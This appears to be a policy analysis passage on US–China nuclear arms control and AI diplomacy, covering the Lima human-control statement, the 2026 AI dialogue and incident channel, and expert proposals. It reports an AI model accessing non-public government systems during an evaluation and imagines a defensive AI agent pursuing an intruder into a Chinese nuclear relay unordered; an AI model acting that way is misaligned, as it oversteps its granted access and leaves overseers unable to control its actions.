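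Beijing rejected the criticism. In Xinhua's *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026), a defense ministry spokesman cited the notice as proof of China's good conduct. Li Chijiang, a Chinese diplomat, told the Geneva conference that China had notified "the US and other countries" and had acted responsibly, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). Neither man is quoted on how many hours' notice China gave. Two hours is still advance notice, so both governments' accounts could be true.

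Two hours' notice is much less than the 24 hours that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1988. It might be enough to stop a missile-warning crew from mistaking a test for an attack, provided the message reached the crew, as Norway's did not in 1995. It would be much less useful for clearing ships and aircraft from the area where the missile was due to fall. The United States and 40 other countries signed a statement committing to give advance notice of such launches, and criticized recent tests in the Pacific for departing from normal practice.

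Political relations, including tension over Taiwan, seem to have been a poor guide to how much warning China would give before the two tests. China gave the notice that Washington praised soon after suspending talks because of US arms sales to Taiwan, and the notice that Washington criticized two months after Trump and Xi had endorsed "strategic stability" in Beijing. Washington's reactions may have differed partly because the Biden administration was looking for signs of progress, while the Trump administration was campaigning against China's buildup. China's navy may also be more secretive than its missile force, especially about where its submarines operate.

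### Quiet contacts about nuclear testing

By the time of the submarine launch, American and Chinese officials were talking about nuclear weapons again, though not in the format of 2023. In February 2026, Washington publicly accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The alleged explosion had a force of about 10 tons of TNT, roughly one fifteen-hundredth that of the Hiroshima bomb. A nuclear explosion of any size would violate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which both countries have signed.

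China denied the charge. The treaty's monitoring organization detected two very small seismic events on June 22, 2020, but could not determine their cause from its data. *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026) gives this account while summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report that US officials had raised the matter with China on the sidelines of international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The officials also discussed China's growing arsenal, about which Sun's delegation had revealed little in 2023.

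In October, CNN reported that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's nuclear facilities, including weapons laboratories and perhaps test sites. CNN's source said China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Three days later, senior Chinese officials denied having proposed such visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). An informal remark by a junior Chinese official could explain both accounts. The Chinese news site Guancha described the contacts as preliminary, low-level and mostly held alongside meetings of the five NPT nuclear powers.

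Visits would be a much larger step than launch notices. A tour of a test site might help answer the American accusation, but visitors could learn about a weapons program that China has always kept closed. In March 2026, China showed diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a nuclear plant in Chongqing, but that plant is no longer in use.

On May 1, the United States, Britain and France had made a more modest proposal that the five powers discuss ways of detecting nuclear tests of any size, as a confidence-building measure. Officials from all five met in New York in the week of October 5, but none of the governments has said what they discussed. On October 8, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, Christopher Yeaw, repeated the accusation against China at a public event and argued that the treaty's monitoring system could not verify a ban on very small tests. Several diplomats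 found his presentation "confrontational," and the Arms Control Association considers the prospects for the proposed talks murky.

Taiwan does not appear in these accounts as a condition for the contacts or an obstacle to them, possibly because the contacts were informal and secret. Chinese officials could answer an accusation in a side room at a UN meeting without conceding that the political atmosphere had improved, but a formal second round in Washington or Beijing would have invited questions about Lin's condition. In December 2026, the Arms Control Association still counted the November 2023 meeting as the two countries' last on nuclear arms control.

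## The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, four months after Beijing suspended the nuclear talks, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made this statement before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The commitment is a single unsigned sentence that does not mention AI, and each government published it in its own readout.

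### The route to Lima

The United States had made its half of the commitment two years earlier, when it promised to keep a human "in the loop" in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). In the same passage, on accidental and unauthorized launches, the Pentagon argued that American forces could survive a first strike, so the country did not have to rely on firing while under attack. It also expected a president to have time for "full deliberation" in the most plausible crises. Elsewhere in the review, it listed emerging technologies among the subjects it wanted to discuss with Beijing.

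That discussion eventually began in talks about AI rather than the nuclear talks. At their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to work together on AI safety and risk. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, two weeks after the State Department disclosed that China had declined a second nuclear meeting. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about US technology restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint text. The two governments also co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly that year, but both dealt with civilian AI.

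China had a chance to endorse human control of nuclear weapons in September 2024, at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a nonbinding "blueprint for action." About 30 others that sent officials, including China, did not, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). China had endorsed a more modest "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023.

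The nuclear clause of the blueprint, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France had used nearly the same phrase in 2022, so China would have been adopting the language of three Western nuclear powers. The word "informing" also extends the clause to the warning and planning that come before a decision. Either point could explain China's refusal, but China may instead have objected to one of the many other military uses of AI that the blueprint covered. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* notes that China had also refused to make a commitment before Seoul, as the White House had already disclosed.

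Ten weeks later in Lima, "informing" and "executing" were gone.

### The two readouts compared

Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both governments' official English readouts one after the other. The White House also published the American text as *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
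|---|---|---|
| AI talks so far | "Candid and constructive" | "Candid and constructive" |
| Goals for AI | Address risks, improve safety, cooperate internationally, promote AI for good | Cooperate internationally, promote AI for good |
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need" for human control over the decision to use them | The presidents "stressed the need" for human control over the decision to use them |
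| Military AI | The leaders stressed developing it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned |
| Taiwan | Biden opposed unilateral changes by either side and called for an end to destabilizing Chinese military activity | Xi called Taiwan a red line and wanted Washington to oppose independence and support reunification |
| The suspended nuclear talks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Arms sales to Taiwan | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

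On nuclear weapons, the two versions differ only in the verb. In both, the leaders agree on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Negotiators presumably settled that phrase in advance, since two governments writing independently would be unlikely to match word for word.

The Chinese readout does not mention AI risks, AI safety or military AI. The omission of military AI matters most, because a line on it could have given Washington a basis for asking about Chinese software for warning or targeting. Xi may not have agreed to that line, or he may have agreed and his officials, who choose what goes into the readout, preferred not to publicize it.

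In the Chinese-language text, which Han and Yang reported for the news agency Xinhua, the nuclear commitment is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance. The clause is slightly ambiguous and could mean either that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two countries should uphold a decision that humans control the weapons' use. The Foreign Ministry's English version has the first meaning, and the practical difference is small.

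Both governments put the commitment next to their remarks on AI, so readers can reasonably take it to be about AI. The two leaders agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but news reports sometimes made the commitment sound broader. Dawn's headline, *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024), could suggest that they had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear forces altogether.

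### Taiwan at the same meeting

In Lima, Xi named four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political path and system, and its right to development. He called them "the most important guardrails and safety nets" for the relationship. American officials usually use "guardrails" to mean military channels and other arrangements that keep competition from turning into war. In Xi's usage, the main protection against conflict was American respect for China's political demands, starting with Taiwan.

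Xi also asked that Washington "unequivocally" oppose Taiwan independence. China published the request in its readout, nearly two years before Xi repeated it at the White House in September 2026. By China's account, Biden replied with the usual American position that the United States "does not support" independence. According to the White House readout, Biden cited the Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances, both of which Beijing rejects.

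Xi got none of what he asked for on Taiwan but still agreed to the sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima. Washington had not paused its arms sales, and those it approved that October were worth up to about twice as much as those in the months before Beijing suspended the nuclear talks. Arms sales were therefore not enough to prevent every agreement on nuclear weapons.

### What the sentence covers

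The Biden–Xi statement applies to only one of the five stages between detecting an attack and delivering a weapon, which is the leader's choice. AI can still influence the warning, assessment and options the leader relies on to make that choice.

US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, already uses AI. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. In October 2024, a month before Lima, the commander at the time had praised AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities." Neither commander described anything that would break the Lima commitment. Daryl Kimball quotes both remarks in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that faster operations could weaken human oversight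 of nuclear plans as well as of the final decision.

The sentence also does not cover conventional strikes or cyberattacks on nuclear systems, because neither requires a decision to use a nuclear weapon. Either could still provoke a nuclear response. American and Chinese experts addressed this danger in a September 2026 proposal, which *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (The News International, 2026) describes as building on the Lima principle.

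The sentence also does not cover raising the alert level, threatening a nuclear strike or ending a nuclear war. The American review of 2022 does cover ending a war, since it requires human involvement in decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

### What "human control" could mean

If an AI system reports an incoming attack, ranks the possible responses and recommends one, and a president with six minutes left approves it, either government could call this human control because a person made the decision. A stricter definition would require enough time to question the warning and a way to check it against evidence the AI had not processed. The Pentagon claimed in 2022 that a president would have time to deliberate, which suggests that Washington accepts part of the stricter definition, but neither readout mentions time.

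The sentence also does not specify when the person has to decide. During a crisis, a leader could switch on a system that would retaliate automatically if the capital were destroyed, and say that switching it on was the human decision. Most people would probably think this violated the commitment's purpose, but it is harder to show that it violated the wording. A system like the Soviet Perimeter would arguably comply, since the local commanders who received launch authority would be people.

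Beijing may also care more about which human controls nuclear weapons than about whether a human does. Lonergan notes that China considers AI a risk to the security of its government and the Communist Party as well as to international security. The Party insists on controlling the armed forces, so it has its own reason to keep a machine, or a junior officer, from starting a nuclear war. Beijing may therefore understand the commitment mainly as protecting the authority of China's top leaders, while Americans think more about preventing software errors, though this is an inference. The two concerns lead to the same policy in most cases. They could lead to different policies if China's leaders were cut off from their forces, because a leader worried about disobedience might then trust an automatic system more than a local commander.

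### Why no one can verify it

Neither side offered the other a way to check compliance, and it is hard to think of one that would work. An inspector could confirm that a command post had officers in it, but not that they would question a computer's advice during an attack. An inspector who examined the software could not be sure that the military would run the same version the next day. The inspection would also reveal how the country sends nuclear orders, which an enemy would need to know to block them.

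China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which is some indirect evidence of human control. Crews would have to install those warheads before a launch, so a computer could not fire the weapons by itself. Most deployed American warheads have no such physical barrier, so Beijing has to rely more on what Washington publishes about its procedures.

The two governments could still tell each other which steps need a person's approval, or how officers would confirm a warning, without revealing the software. Those descriptions might be false or incomplete, but specific false statements are riskier to make than vague ones because defectors, leaks and intelligence can contradict them.

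### Is the promise worth anything?

After the Lima meeting, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told a reporter that he did not believe there was "an imminent risk" of either country handing control of its nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He worried instead about a "long-term strategic risk" that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing about either technology.

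If both countries would have kept launch decisions under human control anyway, the promise did not directly make nuclear war less likely. It could still have some value if one government doubted the other's intentions. A Chinese planner who feared that Washington was secretly automating its forces had slightly less reason to do the same after Lima. But the promise would do little to reassure a deeply suspicious planner, because a government that was automating its forces could have made the same statement.

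The statement could matter more later if faster weapons make militaries more interested in automation. An official who opposed automation could then point to the president's promise to keep humans in control. Breaking a public promise to a rival would also do some diplomatic harm. Neither effect is easy to measure, and Sullivan acknowledged he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out what Biden had agreed to.

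Sullivan defended the agreement as a beginning, saying that "you need to start somewhere" and that the two countries were building a foundation for work on nuclear risk. He did not predict further steps, which he said would be up to Beijing.

The two governments have held no formal nuclear arms control consultations since the statement, so it has not yet led to the talks Sullivan hoped for. It may have helped prepare for the 2026 AI dialogue, but that came almost two years later, under a different American president who had his own reasons for wanting a deal.

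An easy promise could also do some harm by focusing leaders on the wrong danger. If they believe they have dealt with the risks of AI in nuclear weapons by ruling out a computer that launches missiles by itself, they may pay less attention to the software that detects incoming attacks.

### Why Beijing agreed

Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position since refusing to endorse the Seoul blueprint. He would not speak for Beijing. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said, referring to the 2023 summit. "We had this agreement today." The explanations below are therefore inferred from the texts and the circumstances, and some have more support than others.

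The best-supported explanation for China's agreement is that the commitment required China to give up very little. It did not limit the Chinese arsenal, require Beijing to reveal anything about its forces, or restrict AI in warning and planning. The launch notices and transparency that Washington had sought in 2023 would have given the Americans information about China's weapons. China rejected broader language in Seoul and accepted narrower language in Lima, which is consistent with it objecting to the scope of the pledge rather than to human control itself. But the forum also changed, and Beijing may simply prefer a bilateral statement with another great power to a document written by a group made up mostly of American allies and partners.

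China may also have wanted to look like a responsible power. Xi told Biden that both countries should "shoulder the responsibilities of major countries," and he named AI as a global challenge on which they should cooperate. The statement on human control gave him an example of such cooperation just before Donald Trump returned to office. It also removed an awkward contrast with the United States after China's refusal in Seoul. Xi's public remarks support this explanation, but they do not show how much this motive mattered to him.

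It probably also helped that Beijing treated the subject as part of AI rather than arms control. In July 2024, it had put off another round of talks on arms control and nonproliferation. The Lima sentence came out of the AI dialogue, which Beijing had never suspended, and it appeared in the AI paragraph of China's readout. Chinese officials could therefore make a statement about nuclear weapons without reopening the nuclear talks or conceding that Washington had met their conditions. Beijing had also kept leaders' meetings separate from suspended arms control talks in 2010, when Hu Jintao attended the nuclear security summit.

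Biden got China's first statement of the principle, which his officials had wanted, but it did not require Beijing to change anything it was known to be doing. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called the agreement "a big victory" for Biden, which seems too strong.

### Later commitments by the two countries

The United States has put a broader version of human control into its own rules. In October 2024, a Biden administration security memo prohibited agencies from using AI in ways that removed people from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. A later president can replace a memo, but that December Congress passed an annual defense law that made it US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take deliberate action to carry out a president's nuclear order. The law emphasizes carrying out orders rather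 than the information that leads to them, and it includes no penalty.

In 2025, Mexico proposed a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. The text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), cites the Lima commitment and urges other countries to make similar ones. It describes that commitment as made "in the context of" developing military AI. This wording is closer to the American readout than to the Chinese one, which does not mention military AI.

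The General Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea, Israel and three other countries voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China did not vote against it, but the UN summary does not list the countries that abstained, so it does not show whether China voted for the resolution, abstained or did not vote.

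| Text | What people should control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Own policy | Not a party |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
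| UN resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI | Voted against | Not among the opponents |

The United States thus opposed a resolution that cited its own commitment with approval. Britain and France also opposed it, although their policy on human control goes further than the Lima sentence. Their votes suggest that they were not objecting to the principle of human control. The resolution also urges nuclear powers to publish policies showing how they keep their systems under human control, and it begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Nuclear powers often oppose texts that call for disarmament or ask them to explain how their forces work, so these passages may explain some of the votes.

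The American vote probably also reflected the Trump administration's wider view of AI. The US delegation explained its vote against a separate resolution on military AI in general by warning of "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology, according to Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This reasoning may not fully apply to the nuclear resolution. Washington had supported a similar general resolution in 2024, before Trump took office. The United States argued in an October 2025 speech, *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), that AI would "improve international stability."

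The text of the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, invited governments to start putting the principles from The Hague and Seoul into practice, according to REAIM. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, and the United States and China did not. China had not endorsed the Seoul text either, but the United States had. The two countries' positions had moved closer since Lima, mainly because Washington had grown less willing to join multilateral commitments.

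No joint text seems to have defined the Lima commitment since. China's readout of the September 2026 summit includes the line "AI must be kept under human control," which Lonergan sees as an echo of Lima. The line applies to all AI but does not mention nuclear weapons or explain what control requires. The leaders' understanding on military AI that November did not define human control either. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that the principle will mean little until governments turn it into "operational safeguards."

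One reason for the delay may be that governments want to keep their options open while they learn how to use a technology. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists this as an obstacle to agreements on AI, along with how fast the technology changes. But its researchers think people often exaggerate the problem of speed, because militaries adopt new tools slowly enough that an agreement could stay relevant for years. If they are right, Washington and Beijing could already discuss a concrete case, such as whether a leader may order a launch when the only evidence of an attack comes through an AI system.

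## The 2026 AI dialogue and incident channel

In May 2026, eighteen months after Lima, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI. In September they gave the talks a name and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would be much broader than the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, but China did not mention it in its account of the meeting.

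### How AI returned to the leaders' agenda

Before Trump's trip to Beijing, reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether the two countries planned to launch an official AI dialogue there. A spokesperson replied that there was nothing specific to announce. An analysis from Fudan University took this answer as a sign that diplomats on both sides were working on the idea, and it was apparently right. On May 19, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). DigiChina's editors called the promise of the new channels "uncertain" in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views from soon after the trip.

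In July, Reuters reported that officials were planning the talks. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of the most advanced AI models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on July 17. But the two leaders had agreed to the dialogue two months before the conference, so the partnerships can at most have added to Washington's interest.

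Shortly before the summit, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. According to Lonergan, US officials proposed a dialogue through which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

At the White House on September 24, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The summit seemed at first to have produced little on AI. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the US nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) reported that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late on September 25, the White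 House published a list of outcomes that included the dialogue and the channel. China published its own list the next day.

### The two September texts

The American column below comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese column combines Beijing's readout of the leaders' meeting with its one-page list of outcomes.

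| Subject | American text | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits, and prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" | A communication mechanism |
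| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two governments agreed on the main points but not on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had chosen "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, over "artificial intelligence." China kept using "AI." In Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the leaders' November meeting, "super intelligence" appears only in the summary of Trump's remarks, while Xi speaks of AI. The difference is probably only in labels, but it could cause trouble if an accident involved simple or outdated software, because an American official might not consider that an "SI incident."

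The two governments also described the purpose of the talks differently. On September 28, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's director of science and technology policy, was more guarded, writing that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). An incident channel fits within that limit more easily than a shared rule on military AI would, since the channel would not govern anyone's technology.

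### Who runs the channel, and what it is for

Neither government has said which office would staff the channel. Bessent and He, who led the preparatory talks, mainly handle economic policy. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), officials discussed AI during consultations on trade.

In China, the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control is a more obvious choice than trade officials for handling a warning about military software. According to AsiaOne, AI is a formal responsibility of the department, whose head led the Chinese side at the 2023 nuclear consultations, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others share the subject. Moving the dialogue to the arms control department would bring in people who understand nuclear forces, but it would also put the AI talks in the same office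 as the nuclear talks that Beijing suspended over Taiwan. The trade channel may be safer for the AI talks, because Beijing kept its economic talks with Washington going in 2010 when it cut off military ones.

The channel's purpose, like its staffing, is unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent has since spoken only of "serious incidents."

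A June 2026 case shows why the definition of "serious" matters. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the same thing happened to a Chinese government service, Washington would have to tell Beijing under a definition that covers unauthorized entry into a government system, but would have nothing to report if "serious" means harmful. Washington could tell Beijing only if the company had told Washington first.

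Christopher LaRoche made a related objection in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes. He argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to report an incident or common understanding of how to respond to a report. Without them, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the American plans on November 10, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command." China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject.

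It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had still not announced a date for it. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 would advance the dialogue, so either government could count that conversation as the exchange. But neither China's account of Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a session of the dialogue. A working meeting between specialists would have been more useful than a brief conversation between presidents, because the two sides need to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers when the other side calls.

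### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In public, the two leaders repeated their disagreement from September. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

On November 20, after returning to Washington, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on something more specific, "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He listed the agreement among the trip's main achievements and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it.

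China's version is different. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control." This is broader than what Bessent described in that it covers all AI, but Xinhua does not mention military decisions. It also presents the statement as something Xi called for, not something the two leaders agreed on. The same report does describe an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so Chinese officials seem to have chosen with some care what to describe as agreed.

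Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report does not record an agreement on military AI either. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week after Bessent's interview, neither side had explained how the reported agreement would work.

Bessent probably did not invent Xi's agreement with Trump that humans should keep control of weapons. That is already China's public position. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, stated it at a UN meeting in June, so Xi could have agreed without conceding anything. But Bessent also had a reason to present a friendly exchange as an agreement, because the trip had produced few other results. Beijing's silence on military AI after Shenzhen was not new, since it had also left the subject out of its Lima readout.

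The Lima sentence was narrow, but both governments published it in the same words. Bessent's version covers far more, and he worded it two ways in one sentence. The table applies each wording to five cases.

| Case | Lima: "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Bessent: "any military decisions" | Bessent: "major military actions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a nuclear strike | Covered | Covered | Covered |
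| Starting a large conventional attack | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A drone choosing a single target | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A military AI agent breaking into a foreign network | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Software reporting an incoming attack | Not covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |

The broader wording would affect weapons that both countries may want. Drones that lose their radio link, for example, are much more useful if they can pick targets without human approval. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. Neither military is likely to have accepted a limit on "any" decision after one conversation between presidents. The narrower wording, about major actions, is more plausible and would require much less change.

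Bessent also said humans should be "involved," which is weaker than the "human control" in the Lima text, because an officer who is notified that a strike is about to begin is arguably involved in it without controlling it.

### What American and Chinese experts proposed

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had already published proposals for more precise rules in September 2026, about two weeks before the Washington summit. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

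Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and control, or on its most important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country it attacked might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

Jiang proposed several measures, which AsiaOne describes:

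- a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons
- a ban on AI attacking nuclear command systems autonomously
- protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare
- a shared definition of "meaningful human control"
- a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents

The first measure restates the Lima commitment, and the second goes well beyond it. The shared definition responds to a weakness in both Lima and Shenzhen, since two governments can use the same words to justify very different amounts of automation.

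These proposals would put nuclear command systems off limits to autonomous AI, but a general could still order an AI-assisted intrusion into a Chinese or American nuclear network without breaking either expert's rule. A complete ban on such intrusions would be safer for both countries but harder to agree on, because each side probably wants to know what is happening inside the other's command system and could not easily prove that it had stopped looking.

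If the rules accept intrusions that a government orders but don't hold it responsible for autonomous ones, an official caught in the middle of an intrusion could blame the software. A rule that each country must answer for its AI agents, whatever their orders, would remove that excuse. AsiaOne does not mention such a rule in its account of either proposal.

Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Their institute also runs CATALINK, a project that aims to build a resilient global communications system that could help prevent conflicts or keep them from getting worse. Such a system would matter if a cyberattack had damaged ordinary links or made officials distrust them. A rule about one kind of network would also be the sort of small agreement that Perry World House's researchers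 favor.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that would not reveal sensitive details. He warned that distrust between the governments could hinder even these exchanges.

### An intrusion that nobody ordered

Suppose the US military runs an AI agent that defends one of its supply networks, and an officer has given it general permission to pursue intruders. The agent follows an intruder into a relay station's computers in China without recognizing that the station carries orders to nuclear missile bases. This case is invented, but it illustrates a danger Jiang describes, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically and the other country mistakes the response for an attack.

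| Minute | What happens | Measure that would help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the relay. Its American operators notice nothing unusual. | Sisson's rule, if engineers build it into the agent's permissions |
| 2 | Chinese security software detects the agent and disconnects the relay. A missile base loses one of its links to headquarters. | A resilient backup link for the base |
| 5 | Chinese officers ask whether the United States is trying to block a nuclear order. | Earlier talks about how such accidents could happen |
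| 8 | Beijing asks Washington whether the agent is American. | Jiang's military hotline |
| 12 | The American duty officer does not know, and says so. | Agreed rules on who must answer and how quickly |
| 20 | American engineers find the agent and shut it down. Washington tells Beijing. | Chan's limited exchange of technical information |
| 25 | Chinese engineers see the activity stop. They keep the relay disconnected while they check it. | An agreed procedure for what each side does after an alert |

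At minute 0, Sisson's rule would help only if the agent could detect that it had reached a nuclear network, and an outsider's software might well be unable to do so. A safer version would stop the agent at the edge of any foreign network until a person approved the next step, though this would slow the military's pursuit of intruders. Jiang's shared definition matters here too, because the officer who gave general permission in advance might say that a human had authorized the pursuit, while Beijing would probably say that no human had decided to enter the relay.

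A ban on autonomous intrusions could make the fifth minute worse. If Chinese officers believed that American AI agents followed the ban, they might conclude that a person had ordered this intrusion. They would need to know in advance that an agent can break the ban by accident, which is a good reason for specialists to discuss such cases in calm periods.

The American duty officer has little information to offer at minute 12 but should reply anyway. AsiaOne notes that a government could use a hotline to say an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Only "still under investigation" would be honest this early. The officer could say that Washington knows of no order for the intrusion, that a search has begun, and that another message will follow within ten minutes. A flat denial would be worse, because Washington would have to withdraw it eight minutes later.

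The message at minute 20 should be more detailed. It could include:

- confirmation that the agent is American and that nobody ordered it into the relay
- when it entered, and from which network addresses
- whether it copied or changed anything, as far as engineers know
- the exact time at which they shut it down
- a statement that US nuclear forces have not changed their alert level
- the time of the next message

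To write this message, the duty officer would need to reach Cyber Command, the intelligence agencies and perhaps the company that built the model, all within minutes. If the channel ended at the Treasury, that would require another call. On the Chinese side, whoever received the message would have to pass it quickly to the people deciding what the lost link meant. Neither government has said it has such an arrangement.

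### Objections to an incident channel

The most practical objection is that nobody would answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points to China's refusal to take American calls about the balloon in 2023. She argues that junior Chinese officers cannot act on their own, because nobody in the system wants to talk to Americans until top leaders have decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer." In the scenario, Beijing might therefore never ask its question at minute 8, and Washington might not learn that its agent had gone astray until its own engineers happened to notice.

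Using written notices instead of calls would partly solve this problem. Someone has to answer a call, but an office that is always staffed can receive a written message and pass it on without asking permission to reply. The American and Soviet risk reduction centers worked this way. Leaders could also approve a few standard replies in advance, such as "received, investigating." Washington could then deliver a warning even if no one in Beijing wanted to talk, though this would not make Beijing ask its question sooner.

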